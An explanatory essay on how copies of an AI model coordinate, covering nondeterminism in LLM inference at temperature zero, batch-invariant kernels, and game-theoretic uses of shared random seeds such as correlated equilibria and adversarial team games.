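A working system can combine fixed rules with chance. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an Anthropic project in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel.

No agent managed the others. Each usually picked the next most obvious problem, so copies of the same agent were likely to choose the same one. An agent claimed a task by writing a lock, a text file with the task's name, to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git, which synchronised their files, forced the second to pick another. An agent removed its lock after finishing the task and merging its work with the other agents' work.

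Carlini also gave some agents specific jobs, such as removing duplicate code, improving the compiler's speed or writing documentation. Unlike "Leader", such a role specifies which work the agent should do.

Running all the tests took too long, so agents could run a random sample of 1 or 10 per cent. The sample stayed the same for each agent but varied at random from one agent's machine to another. An agent that repeats the same tests can tell whether its latest change has broken something. Because their samples differed, the agents covered all the files between them, whereas a shared 10 per cent sample would have left the other 90 per cent unchecked.

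The locks worked well while there were many separate failing tests to fix. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the locks stopped helping because this was one huge task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this with another random split. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed to work, the fault lay in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and the program could narrow it down further. The agents now ran into different bugs in different files, so they could work in parallel again.

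## Why do copies of a model differ at temperature zero, and what does that do to coordination?

Even under greedy decoding, a model's token scores can shift slightly between runs. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift can change which one scores higher. Two copies with the same prompt then write different texts and may choose different tasks.

### From rounding to a different token

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 makes 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding a second 4 has no effect either. Adding the two 4s first makes 8, and 1,230 + 8 makes 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

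Language models usually run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, and often use the BF16 number format, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 to show that the order of addition can change a result in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, while adding the 1 before the 0.0027 gives exactly 1. A model's scores come from a long series of such sums, many with thousands of terms.

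Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He published in September 2025, explains why the order varies and how that can change the text:

1. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, because this makes better use of the chips. The size of the batch depends on how many other requests are arriving.
2. With a large batch, each core of the chip can work through whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split each sum into parts, spread them over several cores and then add up the partial totals.
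3. Splitting a sum changes the order of its additions, and therefore the rounding, so the scores come out slightly different.
4. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can reverse their order, and the decoder takes the other one.
5. That token becomes part of the text from which the model computes all its later scores, so the two texts can grow further apart.

Yuan, Li and colleagues recorded a case in which a model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. When the same model answered the same question on a different configuration, it gave both tokens about 46.6 per cent, with "have" ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point.

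When two tokens are almost tied, it is hard to predict which will score higher. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, started from a point where two tokens in Llama-3.1-8B were almost tied, then changed the model's input by amounts of up to one hundred-millionth. On a fine grid of such changes, neighbouring points favoured different tokens about 16 per cent of the time. No smooth border separated the inputs that favoured one token from those that favoured the other.

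Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU gave the same result every time, but multiplying a single row on its own gave a different result from multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. An older explanation for varying outputs is that a GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, so if the chip adds up their results as they arrive, the total can vary even when the input doesn't. Some GPU programs do work like this, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that the ones that compute a language model's scores generally don't.

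So the server can be deterministic while its users see varying answers. It would produce the same output if it processed exactly the same set of requests in the same way, but a user controls only one of those requests.

Whether the copies' requests share a batch therefore matters for a team of agents. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-42* that most of the operations involved treat every request in a batch the same way, whatever its position. Two identical requests that start together and stay in the same batch should then get the same text, at least on a single GPU. Identical requests that arrive a second apart or go to different servers may get different text.

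### Hardware, precision and routing

Even with the same batch size, two servers may add numbers in different orders. Software selects different programs for different types of GPU, and the circuits in each generation can round differently. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran an automatic search for the fastest settings on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The search found the same settings on all three chips for only three of nine typical matrix multiplications.

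The number of GPUs matters too. When several GPUs share the work of running a model, they have to combine their partial totals. Yuan, Li and colleagues found that probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two.

Precision determines how much the order of addition can change the result. BF16 keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1, FP16 keeps 10, and FP32 keeps 23. FP32 gives the same total for 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in either order, but it still rounds, so 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 add up to slightly different totals in different orders.

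Mixture-of-experts models may have another source of variation. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Hydari and Iqbal list expert routing and load among the things that can change a model's output. A small shift in the routing scores could send a token to a different expert. In systems that limit how many tokens an expert accepts, other users' tokens could also fill an expert's places.

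It is unclear how much routing contributes to these differences in practice. Thinking Machines Lab's main test used Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, and fixing the order of the additions was enough to make all its answers identical.

### How large is the variation?

In that test, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

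The agreement rate depends on what has to match. Two of these texts, picked at random, use the same words for the birthplace 98.4 per cent of the time, but are identical from start to finish less than 8 per cent of the time. Much of this difference might not matter to an agent. Queens is part of New York City, so the first disagreement was only in wording.

Yuan, Li and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy in June 2025. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

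| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 9%" is the top left entry, which comes from one model on a small test where each problem counts for 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point in BF16. Its texts varied much more than its scores. Across the configurations, the model produced more than one text for over 90 per cent of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32.

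The reasoning models in the table write much longer answers, so they encounter more near-ties. Cooper and colleagues measured how common near-ties are by recording the gap between the top two scores at 2.6 million tokens. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and even a gap of 4 makes the top token 55 times as likely as the runner-up at temperature 1. But about 1 per cent of tokens had a gap below 0.1, which makes the top token at most 11 per cent more likely than the runner-up.

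Moving from one type of GPU to another typically shifted the gap by about 0.06 in BF16. Roughly 0.6 per cent of tokens have a gap smaller than that, and the shift goes in the right direction to reverse the order about half the time. This gives a chance p of about 0.3 per cent that any one token flips. Over a text of L tokens, the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token has a 0.3 per cent chance of differing, the chance of at least one difference is about 59 per cent over 300 tokens and 95 per cent over 1,000. These rough figures fit the results. Depending on the model and the test, 31 to 100 per cent of problems produced different texts on at least two of the three types of GPU. On a single type of GPU, where only the make-up of the batches varied, up to 25 per cent of pairs of runs differed.

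**Single agents.** A small difference in wording may lead an agent to take a different action. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on 500 programming tasks, ten times with each setting. In one of their two set-ups, at the usual sampling temperatures, the median token at which two runs on the same task first differed was token 5 for DeepSWE-preview and token 9 for Qwen3-32B. At temperature zero, these medians rose to only 56 and 32.

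In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero generated identical reasoning for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". Neither run had used a tool yet, so different search results cannot explain the split. The first run searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

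Tools and their surroundings may also have added variation across the experiment, but the overall effect was large. With Devstral-2 at temperature zero in the other set-up, a single attempt solved 35 per cent of the tasks, while about 60 per cent were solved at least once in five attempts. A deterministic agent would get the same result on every attempt under the same conditions.

### Removing the variation

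The direct fix is to use batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and a batch-invariant kernel does the additions for a request in the same order no matter how many other requests are in the batch.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for the three operations that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. In attention, ordinary software might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 one time and into a different number of parts another time. The batch-invariant kernel always uses parts of 256 terms, with the remaining 232 in the last part. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

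This makes the model run more slowly, because the software can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab's matrix multiplication became about 20 per cent slower. Generating 1,000 short replies with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the kernels were not yet highly optimised.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang built on the same approach. Gond and colleagues found that the slowdown was especially large when only a few requests needed identical output. In their test, a server with 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415.

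Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text with the fast kernels and then checks it. It regularly recomputes the latest tokens in fixed-size batches, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token doesn't match, the system discards the text from that point and continues from the last matching token. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

Checking adds little overhead when few requests need it. *CoRun* (2026) compares this method with padding, which fills batches to a fixed shape. When every request had to be deterministic, LLM-42 was slower than both padding and batch-invariant kernels.

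*Vosti* (2026) points out that the serving software around the kernels may process a long prompt in pieces, reuse stored results from an earlier request, or compute several candidate tokens at once. Even an invariant kernel can't prevent copies from differing if that software gives it different input.

Batch-invariant kernels make a model repeatable on one type of GPU, but the model may still give a different answer on another type. Higher precision makes this less likely, but Yuan, Li and colleagues estimate that running everything in FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in FP32, which needs 34 per cent less memory than full FP32.

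Greater precision makes flips rarer but does not rule them out. Cooper and colleagues show that near a tie, the number of tokens at risk is proportional to the size of the noise, so cutting the noise to a tenth also cuts the flips to a tenth. In their tests, the three GPU types produced different texts less often with LayerCast, on between 0 and 0.51 per cent of problems.

Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of the additions in the model's main matrix multiplications and uses only arithmetic that follows the same standard on every chip. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, every text was identical across the three types of GPU. In the twelfth, the text for one problem differed because an attention step that ReproFuse doesn't cover rounded differently on the H100. ReproFuse ran between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. They tested only Nvidia chips,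 so agreement across manufacturers remains an open problem.

Developers who run a model themselves can choose among these methods, but those who pay for access to someone else's server usually can't, and may not even know which chips it uses.

### When copies have to match

Suppose a developer gives two copies the same prompt at temperature zero and relies on them to make the same decisions without communicating. If uncontrolled variation makes them differ in 1 per cent of decisions, the probability that they agree on all 50 decisions in a set of 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the developer would have to reduce disagreement to about one decision in a thousand.

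Larger teams are less likely to agree on every decision. If each of ten copies independently departs from the usual decision 0.5 per cent of the time, any given pair disagrees on about 1 per cent of decisions, and the chance that all ten agree on all of the 50 decisions is only about 8 per cent.

The 1 per cent is an illustration, since the true figure depends on the model, the server and the decision. It may be far lower than the rate at which texts differ, because many differences affect only the wording. It may also rise during a job, because once two copies write different texts, each carries its own forward and they no longer receive the same observation. A fresh prompt for each decision, with no record of earlier reasoning, would prevent a difference between copies from affecting the next decision.

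Copies of a model can't tell when their outputs diverge, because each sees only its own text, which looks as sensible as the other's. For example, two coding agents that independently name the same function might discover that they chose different names only when the program fails.

When the copies can communicate, it is safer for one to decide and the others to read its decision. They then agree even if they would have reached different answers on their own. If they can't communicate during the job, the developer can have the decision made in advance and put it in every prompt.

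**Evidence from teams.** There is little direct evidence on how often uncontrolled variation spoils coordination. Islam and colleagues suggest that rounding causes a significant share of failures in multi-agent systems, but they tested individual models, so this remains a hypothesis.

Runs of a whole team can easily differ for another reason. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that simulated groups of agents said different things from run to run at temperature zero. For two models, what they said varied more at temperature zero than at some higher temperatures. The paper attributes the differences to the agents' names and identifiers, which were new in each run and entered their conversations.

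Cooper and colleagues found a similar problem with Llama-3.2, whose standard prompt includes the date. Runs on either side of midnight therefore received different prompts. This alone changed the measured rate of divergence by up to 37.6 percentage points, until the researchers held the date constant. An experiment on uncontrolled variation in teams would first have to rule out such differences between prompts.

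Reinforcement learning is a clearer example of two systems that need identical results. One program uses the model to generate answers, and another recomputes their probabilities to improve the model. If the two programs round differently, the model learns from answers generated by a slightly different policy from the one being updated.

Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems in three ways. With no correction for the mismatch between the two programs, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. The reward did not collapse when the lab applied a standard statistical correction, or when it made the two programs agree exactly and applied no correction. The experiment shows that small numerical differences can matter when one system relies on another to compute the same thing, although these programs do not divide tasks or choose actions for each other.

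### When copies have to differ

Uncontrolled variation can lead two copies to take different tasks, but this is slow if the variation rarely makes their choices differ. If it separates them in 1 per cent of rounds, they need 100 rounds on average, compared with two if they toss fair coins. They also have a 37 per cent chance of still choosing the same task after 100 rounds.

A developer also can't rely on the 1 per cent figure, because it may change with the number of other users, a new type of chip or an update to the serving software. If the copies' requests always share a batch, the copies may get the same rounding and never separate.

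The variation can also vanish when the model clearly prefers one option. With two possible tokens, a small shift δ in the gap between their scores changes the probability p of the first token by about

p(1 − p)δ

If δ is 0.06, the probability p changes by 1.5 percentage points when p is 0.5, but by only 0.06 points when p is 0.99. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in four models on four types of chip, running each configuration 50 times. The noise in the scores was about the same size everywhere, but it noticeably affected only probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9.

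A small shift in the scores either changes a greedy decoder's choice or has no effect on it. If the model gives task A a probability of 0.99 and task B 0.01, the gap between their scores is about 4.6, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change which task it picks. Two copies that answer with one token and strongly prefer task A will therefore both pick A every time, however much the server's load varies.

Copies that reason at length are more likely to diverge, because they reach many points where the top two tokens are almost equally likely. But copies that reason differently can still choose the same task. In the DivvyBench experiment, unlabelled copies at temperature zero almost never divided all the targets among themselves.

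A team of agents could come to depend on this variation without its developer knowing. Suppose two agents occasionally try to use the same file, and a rounding difference usually leads them to act differently after a few dozen attempts. If the developer switches to batch-invariant kernels to make debugging easier, the agents may keep conflicting indefinitely. A random number in each agent's prompt would have resolved the conflict much sooner and kept working after the switch.

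### The case against full determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues object to making deterministic output the normal goal. In *Stochastic CHAOS* (January 2026), they argue that a language model represents a distribution over possible answers, and that a single fixed answer hides most of it. In their view, testing only that answer overstates how well a model handles rephrased questions, conceals abilities that appear only when the model can try several lines of reasoning, and misses rare but dangerous replies.

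Their first main experiment covers 17 models and four language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers reworded the test questions in several ways without changing the correct answers, then compared a single greedy answer with the majority vote of ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7.

Each model's score is its accuracy on the reworded questions divided by its accuracy on the originals, so a score of 1 means that rewording did no harm. Depending on the task, Claude scored 0.85 to 0.91 with voting and 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding. Most other models also scored higher with voting.

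This supports sampling several answers and combining them. It provides little evidence about uncontrolled variation, because the experiment varied the temperature and the number of answers, not the batches. It also compares ten answers with one, so part of the benefit may come from the majority vote, which makes the final answer less random.

Joshi and colleagues treat greedy decoding as the kind of determinism that batch-invariant kernels are meant to provide. But these kernels don't require temperature zero. A developer can sample at any temperature and give each request its own seed, and the kernels then make every sample repeatable. The temperature and the serving software control different kinds of randomness:

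| | Ordinary serving | Batch-invariant serving |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy decoding** | Only unchosen randomness | No randomness |
| **Sampling with separate seeds** | Chosen and unchosen randomness | Only chosen randomness, which the developer can reproduce |

The ten-answer vote would work just as well in the bottom right cell. A developer could draw ten different answers, then reproduce the same ten later to find out why a vote went wrong.

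Joshi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between randomness by design and the effects of hardware and batching. They also accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging, checking that an update has not broken anything, and some reinforcement learning. They object to making one fixed answer the standard for using and judging models.

Deliberate randomness can improve the performance of some agents. On Bjarnason and colleagues' programming tasks, DeepSWE-preview solved 31 per cent at temperature 1 but only 20 per cent at temperature zero, while Devstral-2 performed almost equally well at 0.2 and zero. A developer who set every agent to temperature zero to make its runs repeatable could therefore lose a good deal of performance and still get runs that differ.

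The kernels that remove uncontrolled variation are slower, which is a good reason not to use them everywhere. The variation barely affects two copies that split tasks A and B by sampling independently. If rounding changes each copy's probability of choosing A from 50 to 48 per cent, they still pick different tasks 49.9 per cent of the time. Slower kernels make more sense when the copies must reach the same answer without communicating, or when a developer needs to replay exactly what an agent did.

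## What does a shared seed add that private randomness cannot?

Agents that each draw their own random numbers can vary their choices but cannot correlate them. Suppose two agents should always take different tasks, A and B, and each should get A half the time. If agent 1 picks A with probability p and agent 2 independently picks A with probability q, both pick A with probability pq. That probability is zero only if p or q is zero, and then one agent never gets A.

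Two numbered agents that see the same coin toss can use it to choose different actions. On heads, agent 1 takes A and agent 2 takes B, and on tails they swap. The coin is a correlation device, which is any signal from outside the game that agents condition their actions on. A shared seed and a mediator who advises each agent in private are also correlation devices.

### Signals that agents want to follow

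Copies of one agent follow a signal because their developer writes that into their policy, but agents with different goals might ignore it. Robert Aumann worked out in 1974 when such agents have no reason to ignore it. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews the theory that followed.

Suppose a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known probability distribution P and tells each agent only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither agent can gain by ignoring its recommendation while the other follows. For agent 1, this means that for every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

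Σ_b P(a, b) u₁(a, b) ≥ Σ_b P(a, b) u₁(a′, b)

Here P(a, b) is the probability that the mediator recommends a to agent 1 and b to agent 2, and u₁ is agent 1's payoff. The sums run over every action b the mediator might have recommended to agent 2. The same condition must hold for agent 2.

A Nash equilibrium is a stable set of policies in which the agents choose independently, so that none gains by changing its policy alone. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but the reverse is not true. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates the difference with the game of chicken. Imagine two robots with different owners that meet at a narrow doorway:

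| Chicken | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Without a signal, the game has two deterministic Nash equilibria, in which one robot goes and the other waits, and one randomised equilibrium. If robot 2 goes with probability x, robot 1 earns on average 7(1 − x) by going and 2x + 6(1 − x) by waiting. These are equal when x is 1/3, so in the randomised equilibrium each robot goes with probability 1/3 and earns 14/3, or about 4.67, on average.

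The robots could instead toss a public coin to decide which of them goes. They never collide, and each earns 7 or 2 with equal probability, which averages 4.5. This is less than they earn by mixing privately, because with the coin they never both wait.

A mediator can do better by choosing with equal probability among "robot 1 goes", "robot 2 goes" and "both wait". The average payoff is then (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5, provided that the robots obey:

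- A robot that hears "go" knows that the other heard "wait". It earns 7 by going and would earn 6 by waiting.
- A robot that hears "wait" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard "go" or "wait". It earns (2 + 6)/2 = 4 by waiting and would earn (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5 by going.

| Method | Both go | One goes | Both wait | Average payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private mixing | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4.67 |
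| Public coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Private recommendations | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5 |

The mediator can raise the average to 5.25 by recommending that both robots wait half the time and that each goes alone a quarter of the time. A robot that hears "wait" then earns 14/3 whether or not it obeys, so the mediator can't raise the chance of both waiting any further without giving the robots a reason to disobey.

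A shared seed cannot replace this mediator, because both robots can read the seed. Suppose a number below 1/3 means "robot 1 goes", a number between 1/3 and 2/3 means "robot 2 goes", and a higher number means "both wait". If the number is 0.9, each robot knows that the other is about to wait, so it would rather go and earn 7 than wait and earn 6. If both go, they earn nothing.

Once everyone has read a public signal, the robots must still play a Nash equilibrium of the game, so the signal can only determine which one. No Nash equilibrium of this game gives the two robots more than 9.33 in total, so no public signal can give each of them more than 4.67 on average.

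The mediator's recommendations work because each robot learns only part of the draw. In Aumann's original example, which Forges and Ray retell, a device draws A, B or C. It tells player 1 only whether the result was A and player 2 only whether it was C. Neither player needs private randomness. Aumann emphasises that each player always chooses a definite action, and that the uncertainty comes from what the other player doesn't know.

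Forges and Ray report that in laboratory experiments a large majority of people follow a mediator's recommendations, although it is hard to tell why. They also describe a variant, due to Moulin and Vial, in which players decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation. In their example, the only equilibrium gives each player 3, while a device that chooses among three outcomes gives each player 4 on average. A player who hears that it is about to get 2 would want to switch to another action and get 4. If it has to decide in advance, however, it does better by committing to obey, since choosing its own action would give it at most 8/3. A developer could build this commitment into an agent's software.

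A developer who owns both robots and cares only about their total payoff does not need randomness. The developer can make both robots wait every time, for a total of 12.

### A seed and an index

A shared seed does not by itself break symmetry, because identical agents all receive the same seed. The proof that deterministic copies cannot divide work therefore still applies. Two copies that see the same coin toss and have nothing to tell them apart always pick the same task.

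Setting one sampling seed for all the agents makes a run easier to repeat, but it also removes the private randomness that would have separated the copies. A developer may not intend this second effect, and can avoid it by giving each agent its own seed, computed from the run's seed and the agent's number.

To coordinate through a shared seed, each agent also needs an index, a number that belongs to it alone. The agents can then divide n tasks as follows:

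1. Every agent receives the same seed, the same list of tasks and its own index from 1 to n.
2. In each round, every agent combines the seed with the round number and computes the same random numbers from them.
3. Every agent uses those numbers to shuffle the list in the same way.
4. Agent 1 takes the first task on the shuffled list, agent 2 takes the second, and so on.

Suppose three agents start with the task list A, B, C and compute the numbers 0.70 and 0.31. The first number decides which task goes last. It falls in the top third of the range from 0 to 1, so C stays last. The second decides which of the other two goes second. It falls in the lower half of the range, so A moves to second place. The list is now B, A, C, so agent 1 takes B, agent 2 takes A and agent 3 takes C. All six orders are equally likely, and the agents never clash.

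A fixed assignment by identifier prevents clashes as well as a shared seed does, but the two differ in who gets which task. If task A is worth 2 and task B is worth 1, a fixed assignment gives one agent twice as much as the other in every round. With a random order drawn from the seed, each agent gets 1.5 on average.

Agents that swap tasks every round get the same average and divide the good task more evenly. After 100 rounds, each has had it exactly 50 times. With a random order, an agent gets it between 40 and 60 times in about 96 per cent of cases. A random order is fairer when there is only one round, or when the workload follows a regular pattern. If every second batch is heavy, alternating gives one agent all the heavy ones.

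The seed also makes the assignment unpredictable to outsiders, which neither a fixed assignment nor a rotation can do. Suppose two agents take turns monitoring a network, and one of them is worse at spotting a certain attack. An attacker who knows the schedule can wait for that agent's turn. If the agents set the schedule with a secret seed, the attacker has to guess when that turn will come.

### Exploring together

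Agents can use a shared seed during training. If two agents each try an unfamiliar action one time in ten, using private draws, they will try it together only one time in 100. With a shared draw, they can try it together one time in ten, which matters if the action earns a reward only when both take it.

Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018) built this into a training method called MACKRL, described in *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*. It relies on common knowledge, meaning facts that all the agents know, that they all know the others know, and so on. For example, if two units on a battlefield can see each other and know how far each can see, each can work out which enemies they can both see. A seed that all the agents received in advance is also common knowledge.

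Both agents use their common knowledge to compute the same probabilities for each pair of actions. The shared seed makes them draw the same pair, and each agent then carries out its own action from that pair. The draw can also select delegation, where each agent decides alone using everything it can see. Delegating is useful when the agents have little common knowledge but one of them has noticed something important.

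The first test of MACKRL was a small game with two possible payoff tables. Sometimes both agents learned which table applied and knew that the other had learned it, and sometimes each found out separately and couldn't tell whether the other knew. MACKRL did better than agents that always decided alone and agents that used only common knowledge, except at the extremes where one of those approaches was already enough.

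They then trained teams on three battle scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft II. In all three, MACKRL learned faster and reached a better final result than Central-V, a similar method without joint decisions. It also learned faster than QMIX, the strongest existing method, though the two ended at about the same level.

These experiments show the value of joint decisions based on common knowledge, but they do not isolate the seed's contribution, because no version of MACKRL made the same joint decisions with private draws. After training, the agents always took the most probable option and no longer needed a seed. This fits the theorem that a team with a common goal and no opponent who anticipates its actions always has an optimal deterministic policy.

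### A team against an opponent

A team may still need randomness after training if it faces an opponent who knows its policy. Suppose two robots have to carry a load through one of two doors. They score 1 if they choose the same door and the opponent has blocked the other, and 0 otherwise. The opponent knows their policies but not their random numbers.

If the robots are deterministic, the opponent blocks the door they always use, and they score 0.

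With private coins, suppose robot 1 goes to door A with probability p and robot 2 with probability q. They meet at A with probability pq and at B with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The opponent blocks the more likely meeting place, so the robots succeed with the smaller probability. The product of the two probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16, so the smaller one cannot exceed 1/4. The robots reach this limit by each tossing a fair coin, but they then fail half the time because they go to different doors.

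If the robots share a coin flip that the opponent can't see, they can both go to the door it picks. The opponent blocks that door half the time, so they score 1/2. No strategy can do better, because an opponent who blocks a door at random stops them at least half the time.

Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) study an equivalent game in *Dicey Games* and point out that, with private coins, it matters who commits first. If the opponent commits first and the robots learn its policy, they can both go to the door it blocks less often and score at least 1/2. If the robots have to commit first, they can secure only 1/4. With a shared coin, they can secure 1/2 even when they commit first.

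Research on such games goes back to *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997), which analysed the best result a team can guarantee when its members randomise separately. Von Stengel and Koller showed that no Nash equilibrium gives the team more than this, according to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023). To do better, the team therefore needs some way to link its members' choices.

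How much a team can gain from a shared seed depends on the game. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) considers a team that scores only if all its members name the same action as the opponent. For example, several agents might have to enter the room where an intruder is hiding at the same moment. If there are m rooms, k agents succeed with probability 1/m using a shared seed, but only 1/mᵏ using private randomness. For three agents and ten rooms, that is one time in ten compared with one in 1,000.

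They also prove that this is the worst case. With payoffs between 0 and 1, k agents with m actions each can always secure at least 1/mᵏ⁻¹ of what they could earn with a shared seed. The agents start from the best shared plan. One agent draws its action with the same probabilities as in the plan, and each of the others chooses uniformly among the actions the plan might assign to it. Each of the others then has at least a 1/m chance of choosing its part of the combination the plan called for.

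In games with randomly generated payoffs, however, Basilico and colleagues found that a shared seed added little. With two teammates and many actions, it raised the team's result by only about 15 per cent on average. Many combinations of actions in such games are likely to give reasonably high payoffs, so a mismatch lowers the result only a little. The seed doubles the score of the robots at the doors because they get nothing from a mismatch.

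The same idea works in games with many steps. *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a team that prepares several deterministic joint plans and draws one just before play begins. In its example, teammates who randomise separately earn K/4, where K is the prize, but they can earn more by drawing one of two joint plans with equal probability.

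*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) treats a team like this as a single player who forgets things. Drawing a joint plan then corresponds to that player randomly picking one deterministic policy at the start and keeping it.

A seed drawn before play contains no information about what teammates observe later. To share those observations, the team needs messages or a mediator who communicates with them during play. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) analyses both advice given only before the game and advice that continues during it.

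### Punishing together

Shared randomness can also help agents with different goals keep an agreement, because punishing an agent that breaks it may require several others to act at once. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study programs that can run each other's code. Before acting, each program simulates the others and punishes any that would break the agreement.

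In one example, three pirates divide some gold. If all three cooperate, each gets 10 pieces. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14. If the other two each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. With private randomness, each of the other programs runs its own simulation and detects the defection at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other. So they both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 earns 10.75 on average. Since this is more than 10, cooperation is not stable. If the other two punish pirate 1 by defecting instead, its average still doesn't fall below 10.

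Full cooperation is stable if all three programs read the same random sequence. When pirate 1 defects, the other two programs simulate the same history and punish together. They can also punish a program for using private random numbers, so pirate 1 cannot pass off a defection as the result of a private coin toss.

### When only some teammates share numbers

Members of a large team may not all have access to the same random numbers. Brice and colleagues consider three teammates and an opponent who each say "heads" or "tails", and the team scores if all four say the same. If each teammate tosses a private coin, the team scores with probability 1/8. If all three see the same coin, the probability rises to 1/2. If two share a coin and the third tosses alone, it is 1/4.

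Now suppose each pair of teammates shares a random number between 0 and 1 that the third cannot see, so each teammate sees two of the three numbers. The best rule is to say "heads" if both numbers are at least some threshold α, and "tails" otherwise. Saying "heads" whenever the two numbers add up to 1 or less scores only 1/6.

All three then say "heads" if all three numbers are at least α, which has probability (1 − α)³. They all say "tails" if two or more of the numbers are below α. A single low number isn't enough, because one teammate can't see it. The probability of two or more low numbers is

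3α²(1 − α) + α³

The opponent names whichever side the team agrees on less often, so the best threshold makes the team equally likely to agree on either side. That threshold is α ≈ 0.347, which gives a probability of about 0.278 for each side. Brice and colleagues prove that no other rule does better. Sharing numbers in pairs therefore improves only slightly on the 1/4 that the team gets from a single shared pair.

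One short message can close the rest of the gap, even if the opponent overhears it. The method comes from *Coordination Through Shared Randomness* (Kurri, Prabhakaran and Sarwate, 2019). Suppose agent 2 shares one secret random bit with agent 1 and another with agent 3. Agent 2 announces whether the two bits are equal, which lets agent 3 work out agent 1's bit. All three agents then know that bit and can use it as their coin. The opponent learns whether the bits match, but agent 1's bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the team scores 1/2.

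### Where a trustworthy seed comes from

If one developer runs all the agents, the program that starts them can draw a seed and give it to each agent. Choosing a seed for agents with different owners takes more care, because whoever picks it can keep trying seeds until one gives a result they favour.

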